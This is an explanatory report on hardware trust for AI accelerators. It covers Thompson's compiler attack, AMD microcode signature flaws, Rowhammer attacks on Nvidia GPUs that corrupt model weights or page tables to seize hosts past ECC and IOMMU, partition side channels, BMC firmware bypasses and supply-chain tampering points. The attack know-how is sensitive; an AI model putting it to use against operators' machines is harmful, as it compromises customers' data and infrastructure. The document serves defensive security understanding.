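# Hardware Trust for AI Accelerators: Software's Dependence on the Chip and the Risks Added by Chiplets

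## What software takes for granted about the chip

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's TPUs are another. Companies run large models on thousands of accelerators at once, often in data centres owned by others. They protect the models and their customers' data mostly with software, such as access controls, encryption and checks on files. That software runs on the same machines, so it works only if the processor, its memory and its built-in control code work as specified. Hardware trust is the problem of deciding when to believe that they do.

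Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. A part is "trusted" in this sense because the claim depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it. Nearly every security claim depends on the chip, which gets much less scrutiny than code does. In *Breaking The x86 ISA* (2017), a talk that listed well-known processor bugs and undocumented instructions, Domas complained that "we blindly trust" the processor. The US standards agency NIST makes the same observation about hardware in general and describes 98 scenarios in which a weakness in a chip leads to a security failure.

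### The layers, from model code to silicon

A request to a language model passes down through several layers before any transistor switches, and each layer depends on the one beneath it.

| Layer | What it does | What it needs from below |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and libraries | Describe the network and call for matrix multiplications | The driver passes on the right operations and the right data |
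| Driver | Turns those calls into commands and hands out accelerator memory | The operating system keeps other programs away from the device |
| Operating system | Decides which program may use which memory and devices | Firmware started the machine cleanly, and the processor enforces the decisions |
| Firmware and microcode | Start the hardware and control it from inside | The circuits check signatures correctly and keep stored keys secret |
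| Silicon | Executes instructions and holds data | The factory built the circuit in the design, and power and clock stay within limits |

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device before the operating system runs. Some NVIDIA GPUs contain an extra processor that takes over start-up and management work from the driver, according to the company's *GSP Firmware*. The driver is therefore split between the host computer and the card, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also have a security processor that takes part in the boot sequence, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. An audit of the operating system and the host's part of the driver leaves out the code that runs on these GPU processors.

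The host's main processor has its own hidden layer, microcode, which translates the instructions a programmer sees into simpler internal ones (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2020, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*). The manufacturer can update microcode after sale, as Intel did to mitigate the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Microcode is proprietary, and outsiders know little about how it works.

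Most of the right-hand column comes down to four assumptions, and researchers have broken each of them somewhere:

- Instructions execute as documented. Most system software relies on a processor core being "fail-stop", meaning that it either computes correctly or visibly stops. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reports that a large fleet of servers contains a few cores that do neither, and that sometimes return a wrong result with no error signal. GPUs have the same trouble. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 GPUs, and the team training Gemini reported them every week or two.
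- Memory keeps its contents. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, review several ways to break this one, including Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory just by accessing the neighbouring rows over and over.
- Isolation holds. The operating system records which program may touch which memory, but the processor does the enforcing. The host matters for the accelerator's sake too: an attacker who controls it can read the data it sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator at all.
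- Keys stay secret. The power a chip draws depends on the data it is handling, so a person who measures the power can sometimes work back to a key. Lee and colleagues consider it much harder to recover a whole model this way, since an accelerator performs many multiplications at once and the weights are vastly larger than a 256-bit key.

### Why a program cannot vouch for its own processor

Suppose a company downloads a model's weights, the hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that training produced, and wants to be sure nobody has altered them. A program reads the file, computes its hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hash the developer published. If they match, the program copies the weights into the accelerator's memory and starts answering requests.

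Checking the hash of a model's weights is an excellent way to detect a tampered download, but it can fail in at least three ways if the hardware has been tampered with. First, the processor computes the hash, so a malicious processor can return the expected value for the wrong file. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang points out in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that a forged hash would make bad code look identical to good code, and the same is true of weights. Second, the weights can change after a correct hash is computed, either on their way into the accelerator or while they sit in its memory. Third, the multiplier circuits can return wrong products for certain inputs even if the weights are intact, which no hash of the weights could reveal. None of these failures requires a large change. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a little noise in a model's parameters dramatically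 altered its predictions.

Repeating the check does not help, because every repetition runs through the same circuits. Exhaustive testing is also impractical. An instruction for an ordinary x86 processor can be up to 15 bytes long, which by Domas's count allows about 1.3 × 10³⁶ candidates. Trying each once, at a billion a second, would take more than 10¹⁹ years and would still miss malicious behaviour that depends on a sequence of instructions.

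The general argument goes back to Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into an executable. Thompson first changed the C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the executable and deleted the changes from the source. After that, compiling the clean source still produced a compiler that added the password to the login program.

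Reading the source could not expose the attack, because the compiler inserted it while translating the source into the running program. Thompson added that he could have chosen a lower level than the compiler, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels: "A well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect."

Microcode also makes the weight-hash attack more plausible. A circuit made in 2024 cannot contain the hash of a model that appears in 2026, so an attacker working only in silicon would need a general-purpose trick, such as a secret signal that makes any comparison come out equal. An attacker who can replace the microcode can add the hash later. In February 2025, Google's security team showed that someone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode on AMD processors, because the processors used a weak hash function to verify the signatures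 on updates. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reposts the team's advisory. Google's demonstration made the instruction that supplies random numbers return 4 every time. As a safeguard, the altered instruction also cleared the flag that marks a number as valid, so correctly written programs would reject the 4. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors, and an operating-system update alone cannot fully fix it.

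Thompson's argument covers checks that depend on the suspect tool, and it has much less force when a check is independent. Such a check seems to have exposed his own compiler. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson actually ran the attack inside his organisation, and a colleague in another department noticed that the compiler's executable grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

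Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* uses an independent compiler to check a suspect one. In the simplest case, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final output matches the suspect executable bit for bit, the source accurately describes that executable. To escape detection, an attacker must have subverted both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved the method formally and tested it on four compilers, including GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

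An operator can apply the same idea to the weights by computing their hash on a second machine with another maker's processor, since the two hashes should match exactly. Running the same prompts on two different accelerators is a less exact test because chips round long sums differently. Any sample of prompts would also miss a change triggered only by a rare input.

For the chip itself, the hard part is finding something to compare. Huang puts it as the lack of any "hardware hash function": no quick calculation ties the chip in a buyer's hand to the design its engineers approved. Inspecting a modern chip means destroying it layer by layer under an electron microscope, or taking it to a building-sized X-ray instrument. Wheeler adds a legal obstacle, since companies that license circuit blocks to chip designers typically forbid them to see what is inside. And even a perfect inspection happens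 in one place while the chip does its work in another. Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, compares this to checking a file's hash on the server, then downloading the file and running it. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".)

Chip makers have responded by moving the important checks into small protected parts of the hardware. A root of trust is the component that everyone assumes works correctly and from which other checks start. As the machine boots, it measures the firmware or configuration by recording a hash to compare with an expected value. Lecture notes from MIT describe a design that also derives the software's secret keys from this measurement, so that altered software gets different keys. Attestation is the device's signed statement of its identity and measurements, which a remote party can check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area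 of the machine designed to keep the machine's own operating system and operator from reading or changing what is inside. Confidential computing means running a workload in a TEE.

These measures remove the operating system and the machine's owner from the trusted computing base, which helps customers who rent the machine, but those customers must still trust the silicon. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) note as a further weakness that existing TEEs commonly rely on mechanisms that do not extend beyond the CPU that implements them. This limit matters more now that a processor often consists of several pieces of silicon.

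### What is inside an accelerator package

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a conventional processor is a single die in a protective package. A chiplet is a die designed to work alongside others in one package. The substrate at the bottom of such a package is a small, dense circuit board that brings in power and connects the package to the outside. The interposer, the layer above the substrate, carries the wires between the chiplets. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive interposers, which contain only wires, from active ones, which also contain logic.

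The dies sit side by side on top, an arrangement engineers call 2.5D. Compute dies do the arithmetic, and input/output dies handle traffic to the host and other accelerators. Stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory or HBM, sit next to them. An accelerator spends much of its time fetching weights, and the short, dense wiring inside a package moves far more data per second than the traces on a circuit board.

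Nvidia's Rubin is a current example. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that it was moving into mass production in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* reports that each package has two compute chiplets, eight stacks of HBM and one or two input/output chiplets. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes a fast link that lets the two compute chiplets operate as one GPU.

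Makers split a circuit across smaller dies partly to improve yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. A simple model puts yield at e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the density of defects. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of dies of 8 square centimetres work. If the same circuit is split into two dies of 4 square centimetres, about 67% of the smaller dies work, so a factory that tests them before assembly throws away much less silicon.

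The second reason is that a single die can only be so large. The machines that print circuits can expose an area of at most about 8.6 square centimetres, called the reticle limit, so a bigger processor has to consist of several dies. This is probably the stronger reason for the largest accelerators, since Rubin's compute dies are each close to the limit rather than small. Chiplets also let a maker use a different manufacturing process for each job. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* infers from photographs that Rubin's input/output circuits are separate chiplets, probably made on an older process than the compute dies. Joining dies has limits too. Nvidia had planned four compute dies for the later Rubin Ultra but reportedly went back to two because of doubts about manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor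 of dual-GPU design*.

The layer table above leaves all of this out. Because a driver addresses a two-die GPU as one device, its developers have no reason to treat the link between the dies as a place where data could leak or change. Security analyses also often treat the package as a single block. Lee and colleagues report that some count HBM as trustworthy as the compute die, on the grounds that nobody can clip a probe onto wires inside a package. That is a fair argument about an outsider with a probe, but it doesn't cover a memory die that was bad on arrival. The exposure is limited for now because nearly all the chiplets in today's 2.5D systems come from one designer and one manufacturer. Williams and colleagues expect this to change soon because mixing suppliers saves money.

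### Four kinds of failure

People use "untrustworthy hardware" for four different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

An accidental flaw is a mistake in the design or a defect in one particular chip. In October 2025 AMD announced that two forms of an instruction on its Zen 5 processors, which supplies random seeds for uses such as encryption keys, could return zero too often while signalling success. A program that correctly checked the success flag would still accept the bad value, which made the accident worse in that one respect than Google's deliberate demonstration. AMD's remedy was microcode and firmware updates, and in the meantime it advised using the unaffected 64-bit form or treating zero as a failure. Running a calculation again on another chip usually exposes a defect in a single chip.

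A hardware Trojan, a malicious change that an attacker can make to a circuit during design or manufacture, is harder to catch. It usually stays dormant until a trigger activates its harmful payload, and if the trigger is rare enough, the Trojan will pass ordinary factory tests. Comparing two chips of the same design won't reveal it if both contain it. The defender has to examine the design or the silicon, or limit what a compromised die can access.

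A counterfeit part is one with a false label, such as a used chip sold as new or a cheap copy. The usual motive is money, and the part can fail early or fall short of its specification without containing a hostile circuit. Huang describes a decade of dealing with fakes and undisclosed substitutions in electronics supply chains. Giving each die an identity that a forger cannot copy would stop most of this, but it would not protect against a Trojan inserted at the genuine factory, because that die would have a genuine identity.

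Physical attacks after delivery don't require a fault in the chip. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who remove a memory module and read the data that remains after the power goes off, tap the wires between memory and processor, or disturb the supply voltage so that the chip miscalculates. Encrypting memory defeats some of these attacks, and locks, guards and tamper-evident seals make the rest harder. Some attacks don't fit neatly into one category. Huang describes how an attacker can buy a product, tamper with it, and return it in its original box to the seller, who resells it. A buyer who verified only the chips' identities might well accept that machine, since every chip that responded to the check could be genuine.

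## How faults below the operating system defeat correct software

Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, is probably the best-documented way to defeat correct software through hardware. Between August 2025 and November 2026, three research groups published Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia GPUs. The earliest could only damage another user's AI model, but later ones gave an ordinary user's program full control of the host machine. The weakness comes from packing memory cells very closely together, unlike a hardware Trojan, which an attacker plants.

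### How reading one row changes another

DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, so they lose some charge. Charge also leaks without any activations, so the memory refreshes every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many graphics and workstation cards. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its bit.

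The number of activations needed has fallen as cells have shrunk. Researchers measured about 139,000 for DDR3 computer memory and about 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports medians of around 11,000 for most of the GDDR6 cards tested.

Memory makers have added a defence called target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can hide the important accesses among many decoys. Each memory access takes roughly four times as long on a GPU as on a CPU, which allows fewer activations between refreshes, but an attacker can make up for this by running many threads at once, which GPUs do well.

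### Ruining a model with one bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips on a separate graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight flips across four of the card's 384 banks, which are blocks of rows that the memory operates independently. Those eight flips were enough to wreck a neural network.

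This happens because of how computers store weights. In the common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent, and flipping the highest of them can multiply a small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, far larger than the values the network adds it to. A single flip of this kind cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points on five image-recognition models. In the worst case, accuracy fell from about 80% to 0.1%, roughly what guessing among a thousand categories would achieve.

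The attack has demanding conditions. The attacker and the victim must share a GPU, usually by taking turns on it, their data must lie in the same memory bank, and the card's error correction must be off. The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own memory, then tries to get the victim's weights placed there. If this works, the victim cannot prevent the damage in software, and a hash check at loading time happens too early to catch it.

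### Taking over the GPU and then the host

Corrupting page tables can do more damage than corrupting model weights. A GPU program refers to memory by virtual addresses, and a page table translates each one into a physical location. The driver gives each process its own table, which keeps one user from accessing another's data. These tables are stored in the GPU's memory, so they are as exposed to Rowhammer as the other data there.

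Suppose a bit flip changes the address in one entry of an attacker's page table so that it points to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can now edit that second table as if it were ordinary data. It can write any address into an entry, and so read or change any location in GPU memory. The driver set up the original tables correctly, and the GPU follows the altered ones as designed.

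Three teams published versions of this attack in 2026. A fourth paper, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, strengthened it and compared the results:

| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | Flips reported | What the attacker reached | IOMMU on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks, or 16 per GB | Another user's model weights | Irrelevant, since the host was not a target |
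| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada cards | 1,032 per GB on average | All GPU and host memory | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Over 1,100 on the RTX 3060, 18 per GB on the A6000 | All GPU and host memory | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 per GB | All GPU memory and administrator control of the host | On |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 per GB | Administrator control of the host, on the A6000 even with error correction on | On or off, depending on the type of error |

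The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) is a circuit in the host that checks each memory request from a device against a list of addresses the device may use. It is the main barrier between a compromised GPU and the rest of the machine.

GDDRHammer is the only one of these studies to test many cards, and it showed that the first result was not specific to one card. Hu and colleagues got bit flips on nearly every RTX A6000, though the rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. A buyer therefore can't learn much about one card by testing another of the same model. Published figures for this attack differ because the paper reports both about 95 flips per bank on the team's main card and an average of 129 per bank across the 16 vulnerable cards. On the main card, GPUHammer's code produced fewer than three flips per bank.

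Most bit flips are useless for a takeover, because a useful flip has to change particular bits of an address. About 9% of the flips that Hu and colleagues found were suitable. Once they had mapped a card's weak cells, they took over the machine in an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They corrupted a table one level higher up, which tells the GPU where to find the page tables, and substituted a forged page table for a real one. They attributed their bit flips to a pattern that activates some rows more often than others. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that the GPU merges repeated requests, so the pattern probably ends up close to an even one. The disagreement is about efficiency and doesn't affect what the attack reached.

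The GPUThor paper states that the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams both demonstrated their attacks with the IOMMU off. The two teams' shared website, *GPU Memory Exploits*, credits both attacks with taking over CPU memory but mentions a disabled IOMMU only in its summary of GeForge, so a reader could conclude that GDDRHammer works with the protection on. The GPUThor paper's statement fits the method, in which the attacker changes a field in a page table entry so that it refers to host memory, then picks any address there. An active IOMMU is meant to block such requests.

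Many machines lack the IOMMU's protection by default. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that default BIOS settings disable it, and Lin and colleagues describe the same default as common on Ubuntu.

GPUBreach is the more worrying result because it works with the IOMMU on. The driver and the GPU have to exchange messages, so the IOMMU must let the GPU write to a few areas of host memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's driver trusted some of the data in those areas without checking it. A compromised GPU could supply values that made the driver overwrite its own memory, which the attacker could use to gain administrator control of the host. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that this step works "by exploiting memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". The final step therefore relies on faulty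 software, but an ordinary user could reach those bugs only by corrupting the GPU's memory first.

The same paper shows that an attacker who controls only the GPU can extract secret keys from Nvidia's library for post-quantum cryptography while another process is using it, and can read a language model's weights out of GPU memory. Changing one branch instruction in a library that performs matrix multiplication also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This change is harder to detect than damaged weights, because a user who rechecked every weight would find nothing wrong.

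### What error-correcting memory stops

Nvidia's standard advice against these attacks was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data so that it can repair small errors. On the RTX A6000, GPUThor's experiments indicate that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in that group, but it can only detect two. Three flips can look exactly like one, so the hardware "repairs" the wrong bit and reports the error as corrected.

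Attacks before GPUThor produced too few bit flips for two to land in the same group, so ECC stopped them. GPUThor activated the important rows far more often and produced more than 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues tested four banks of that card with ECC on and recorded 94 double errors and one triple error that went undetected.

Both kinds are useful to an attacker. A double error shuts down everything running on the GPU and forces a reset. The researchers could cause about one an hour, which they estimate would take a cloud machine offline for 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement, so a dishonest owner could deliberately cause these errors in a working card to get a new one for free.

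Detection was also slow. After a double error, the GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds, and the researchers needed less than one millisecond to take control of a host with its IOMMU off. The undetected triple error caused no crash, and they could combine it with the GPUBreach method to take over a host with its IOMMU on.

ECC still makes the attack much harder. On the A6000, GPUThor took about a minute in total with ECC off. With ECC on, it took about four days to find a usable combination of weak cells without setting off an error, and then under two minutes to complete the takeover. An administrator might notice during those four days, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise would be suspicious. But the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so it has to be read early.

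The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor attack gives administrator control on four cards with ECC enabled. The GPUThor paper supports this for only the A6000, which the team tested with ECC in its own laboratory. The team rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

### Do the results carry over to data-centre accelerators?

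Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack by a GPU program on the HBM used in the largest accelerators. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Hu and colleagues caused none on their eight Ada cards, even after adapting their attack to them. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say their attacks do not currently work on the A100 and H100, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with HBM, and suggest that error correction built into the memory dies probably hides single flips.

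This is evidence that current data-centre parts are harder to attack, but it doesn't show that they are immune. Researchers who attached HBM2 chips to special test equipment found Rowhammer flips after around 20,000 activations, so the underlying weakness exists in at least one generation of HBM. They have not shown that a program on a GPU can activate rows fast enough, and in the right pattern, to get past the defences. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia's notice lists GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected.

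The RTX A6000's memory looked highly resistant in 2025, when the best attack found 16 flips per gigabyte. Attacks improved greatly over the following year, although the hardware didn't change. A failed attack on HBM therefore doesn't show that later attacks will fail, particularly because chip makers keep their defences secret and few outsiders have the equipment to test them.

Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so a double-bit error should no longer bring down every other customer's work. Lin and colleagues expect that an attack using an undetected triple-bit error would still work, if someone could produce one. They also leave open whether GPUBreach would work against GPUs in confidential-computing mode or split into hardware partitions.

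### How Nvidia and cloud providers replied

The Toronto group reported GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor to Nvidia and the large cloud companies before publishing each attack. Nvidia confirmed the GPUHammer problem and recommended ECC in a July 2025 notice, and it gave the GDDRHammer team the same advice. After the GPUBreach report in November 2025, Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, and Nvidia replied that it might update its notice.

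GPUThor made the old advice inadequate. Nvidia published new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, passed on to its security contacts. The guidance recommends a properly configured IOMMU. Nvidia did not assign the attack an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An IOMMU blocks the direct route into host memory, but GPUBreach had already bypassed it through the driver. An IOMMU is therefore worth having, but operators who rely on it also need a driver that checks what the GPU sends.

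Lin and colleagues found two unnamed cloud providers that, contrary to this advice, offered RTX A6000 or A4000 machines with ECC off by default. The providers presumably did this because ECC takes 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%.

### Leaks between partitions of one GPU

Isolation can also fail when no bits in memory have been corrupted. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions so that several customers can use it without affecting one another. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks between such partitions on the GH200 Grace Hopper, a data-centre module that combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU.

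The GPU in a GH200 can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often it reads each region, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. All partitions share a single pool of counters, which runs out when programs touch roughly 360 to 380 regions. A program in one partition can therefore use up the counters and delay the move of data for a program in another partition. The second program measures the delay and decodes it as a 1 or a 0.

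Two cooperating programs can use this as a covert channel, a way to pass messages that the system should not allow. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. That is fast enough to endanger small secrets, since a 256-bit key would take about 0.03 seconds to send. It poses little danger to a large model, because 100 GB of weights would take about three years.

The second leak needs no cooperation from the victim. One driver handles these moves for every partition, and it responds more slowly when a neighbour keeps it busy. The researchers used the delays alone to identify which of several language models a neighbour was running, and were right around 90% of the time or better. They could also estimate the number of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, with an average error of 4.6. Even a customer who ran nothing on the GPU leaked some information about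 programs on the CPU.

Nvidia told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack needs only the shared counters and driver, not a shared link. Nvidia is right that the spy never sees the contents of a prompt, but customers buy partitions for isolation, and some would want to keep the name of their model and the length of their prompts private. The tests assumed that each customer works in a container, a software compartment that shares the host's driver with other containers. This is the strongest separation available on the GH200, because Nvidia's alternative, which gives each customer a separate driver, does not support the GH200's Arm processor.

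### A second computer inside the server

Every attack described so far starts on the GPU and requires the attacker to keep running programs there. An attacker who takes over a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can keep control much longer. The BMC is a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Operators use it to restart servers, view their screens and reinstall their operating systems remotely. It keeps working while the main processor is off, and wiping the server's disks leaves its firmware unchanged.

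A BMC should therefore accept only firmware that its maker has signed. In January 2025 Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, disclosed a flaw in that check, CVE-2024-10237, which Nvidia's security researchers had found. To verify an update, the BMC hashed the parts of the file that a table listed as signed, but it read that table from the update file itself. An attacker could change the table so that the check covered an untouched copy of the genuine code while the BMC installed different code.

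Supermicro's fix was incomplete. In September 2025 the security company Binarly, which sells tools for analysing firmware, reported a way around it (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw involving a different table (CVE-2025-6198). In all three cases the signature was sound, but the verification process relied on data in the unverified file to determine which parts of the file to check.

An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC before using any of these flaws, so they are much more useful for keeping access than for gaining it. Malicious firmware can survive a password change and a new operating system. It can also stay on a rented physical server after one customer leaves, putting the next customer at risk.

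### Patches, settings and new silicon

Faults in the driver and firmware are the easiest to repair. Nvidia's driver could check everything that arrives from the GPU before using it, which would close the GPUBreach route to the host. It could also keep page tables away from users' data or place them unpredictably, so that an attacker could not line one up with a weak memory cell. Lin and colleagues warn that one such defence, restricting the small memory pages their attack relies on, could make some transfers between CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. None of these patches prevents bit flips, so an attacker could still damage another user's model weights.

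Supermicro can fix its signature checks with new firmware too. Cleaning a BMC that an attacker already controls is harder, because the malicious firmware handles the update and could report success without installing anything. It is safer to rewrite the BMC's memory chip with external equipment, which requires a technician at the machine.

Where a patch is missing or late, operators can reduce the risk by turning on both ECC and the IOMMU and by giving each customer a whole GPU. Exclusive use removes the leaks between partitions and protects each customer's weights from other customers. It does not protect the host, since a single user can carry out GPUBreach on an unshared card. These settings also do not protect against someone with physical access who taps the memory bus, as researchers have done to attack TEEs.

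Fixing Rowhammer itself requires different memory chips or memory controllers. One proposal is to count the activations of every row, so that decoys no longer help an attacker. Another is to give the memory extra time to refresh rows during heavy use. Including these features in a memory standard does not guarantee that makers will use them. The DDR5 standard includes a command for that extra refresh time, but Hu and colleagues cite work showing that CPUs with DDR5 memory never issue it. Stronger error correction would make successful attacks rarer, and a cryptographic check on each page-table entry would let the GPU reject altered entries.

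PAGE404 is partly a software problem and partly a hardware one. Nvidia could probably reduce the delays in the shared driver with software, but giving each partition its own counters will probably have to wait for the next chip. Owners of existing Ampere workstation cards can't add any of the hardware defences, so their practical choice is to accept ECC's overhead, watch the error counts, and avoid running untrusted programs on a machine that holds anything valuable.

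## Listing who can alter an accelerator, from design to data centre

A buyer who wants to know whom they are trusting can list, in order, every company that handles the design, the parts or the finished machine. For each company, the buyer asks what its staff could change, copy or swap, and how much skill and access that would take. The handovers between companies belong on the list too, because a delivery driver could swap one chip for another, and the next company would notice only if it had something to compare the delivery with.

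### A chip with a single die

The easiest accelerator to trace is a card with one processor die and separate memory chips on the board, such as the RTX A6000 used in the Rowhammer experiments.

| Step | What someone there could do | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | Hide a circuit in a block that many chip designers buy | Ordinary design skill and a job at the vendor |
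| Chip design | Add a circuit, weaken a security feature or leak the design | Ordinary design skill and a way past colleagues' reviews |
| Design software | Insert a circuit while turning the reviewed design into a layout | Control of the tool or its updates, and close knowledge of how it works |
| Mask making | Change the pattern that the factory prints on every wafer | Access to the layout file, and the skill to edit several layers consistently |
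| Foundry | Add or weaken circuits, copy the design, make extra chips to sell | Access comes with the job, but a useful new circuit needs experts who can interpret someone else's layout |
| Memory maker | Build chips that alter or leak data, or sell poor chips as good ones | A foundry's skills for a new circuit, almost none for a false label |
| Packaging and testing | Swap the die, sell rejects as good parts, use materials that fail early | Access to the production line and little knowledge of circuits |
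| Key provisioning | Copy the secret keys that identify each chip | Access to one computer or database |
| Board and server assembly | Replace firmware, swap chips or add new ones | Soldering equipment, or a cheap device for rewriting flash memory |
| Shipping and installation | Swap the machine, replace firmware, attach a probe | Some time alone with the machine |

An attacker can do the most damage in the early steps, because a change to the design ends up in every chip. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) compares several ways of making a chip and treats a company's own staff as a threat even when the company does everything itself. Outside foundries and vendors of design blocks add further threats, and large chip companies normally use both. AMD's annual report of February 2026 describes licensing circuit blocks from other firms, buying wafers from foundries and employing design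 engineers in several countries.

Tampering with design software is a hardware version of Thompson's compiler attack, since the software can produce a layout that differs from the design even after engineers have carefully reviewed the design. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a malicious tool for programmable chips that corrupts the map assigning a model's weights to the chip's internal memory. Toolmakers also have suppliers. For example, the design tools AMD sells for its own programmable chips depend on software it licenses from others.

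The foundry probably has the best opportunity of anyone outside the design company to alter the chip. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *ToSHI* that it holds the complete layout and the test patterns, and that it runs a confidential process the designer can't supervise. An attacker who knows the test patterns can choose a trigger that the tests will never set off. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes another way past the tests, in which a foundry or block vendor alters the multiply-and-add circuits so that they wear out early. The chip works when the designer tests it but starts making errors later, in use. An operator would probably take this for an ordinary defect and replace the chip.

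Once a die is finished, its circuits are very hard to change. Laboratories can edit a chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. But according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), AI accelerators made on processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for most common ion-beam tools to resolve. An attacker would also have to repeat the work on every chip.

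After this point, replacing a whole chip or its firmware is much easier, and many people have the skills to do it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) shows independent repair shops that salvage valuable chips from dead GPU boards and modify hardware by hand. These businesses aimed to sell working cards, and there is no suggestion that they planted anything, but their work shows that tampering with a board does not require an intelligence agency.

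Stealing keys requires even less hardware skill. The manufacturer or a contractor gives each chip a secret key that the chip later uses to prove its identity, and anyone who copies that key can build a device that passes for the chip. The theft leaves the real chip unchanged, so inspecting the silicon would not reveal it.

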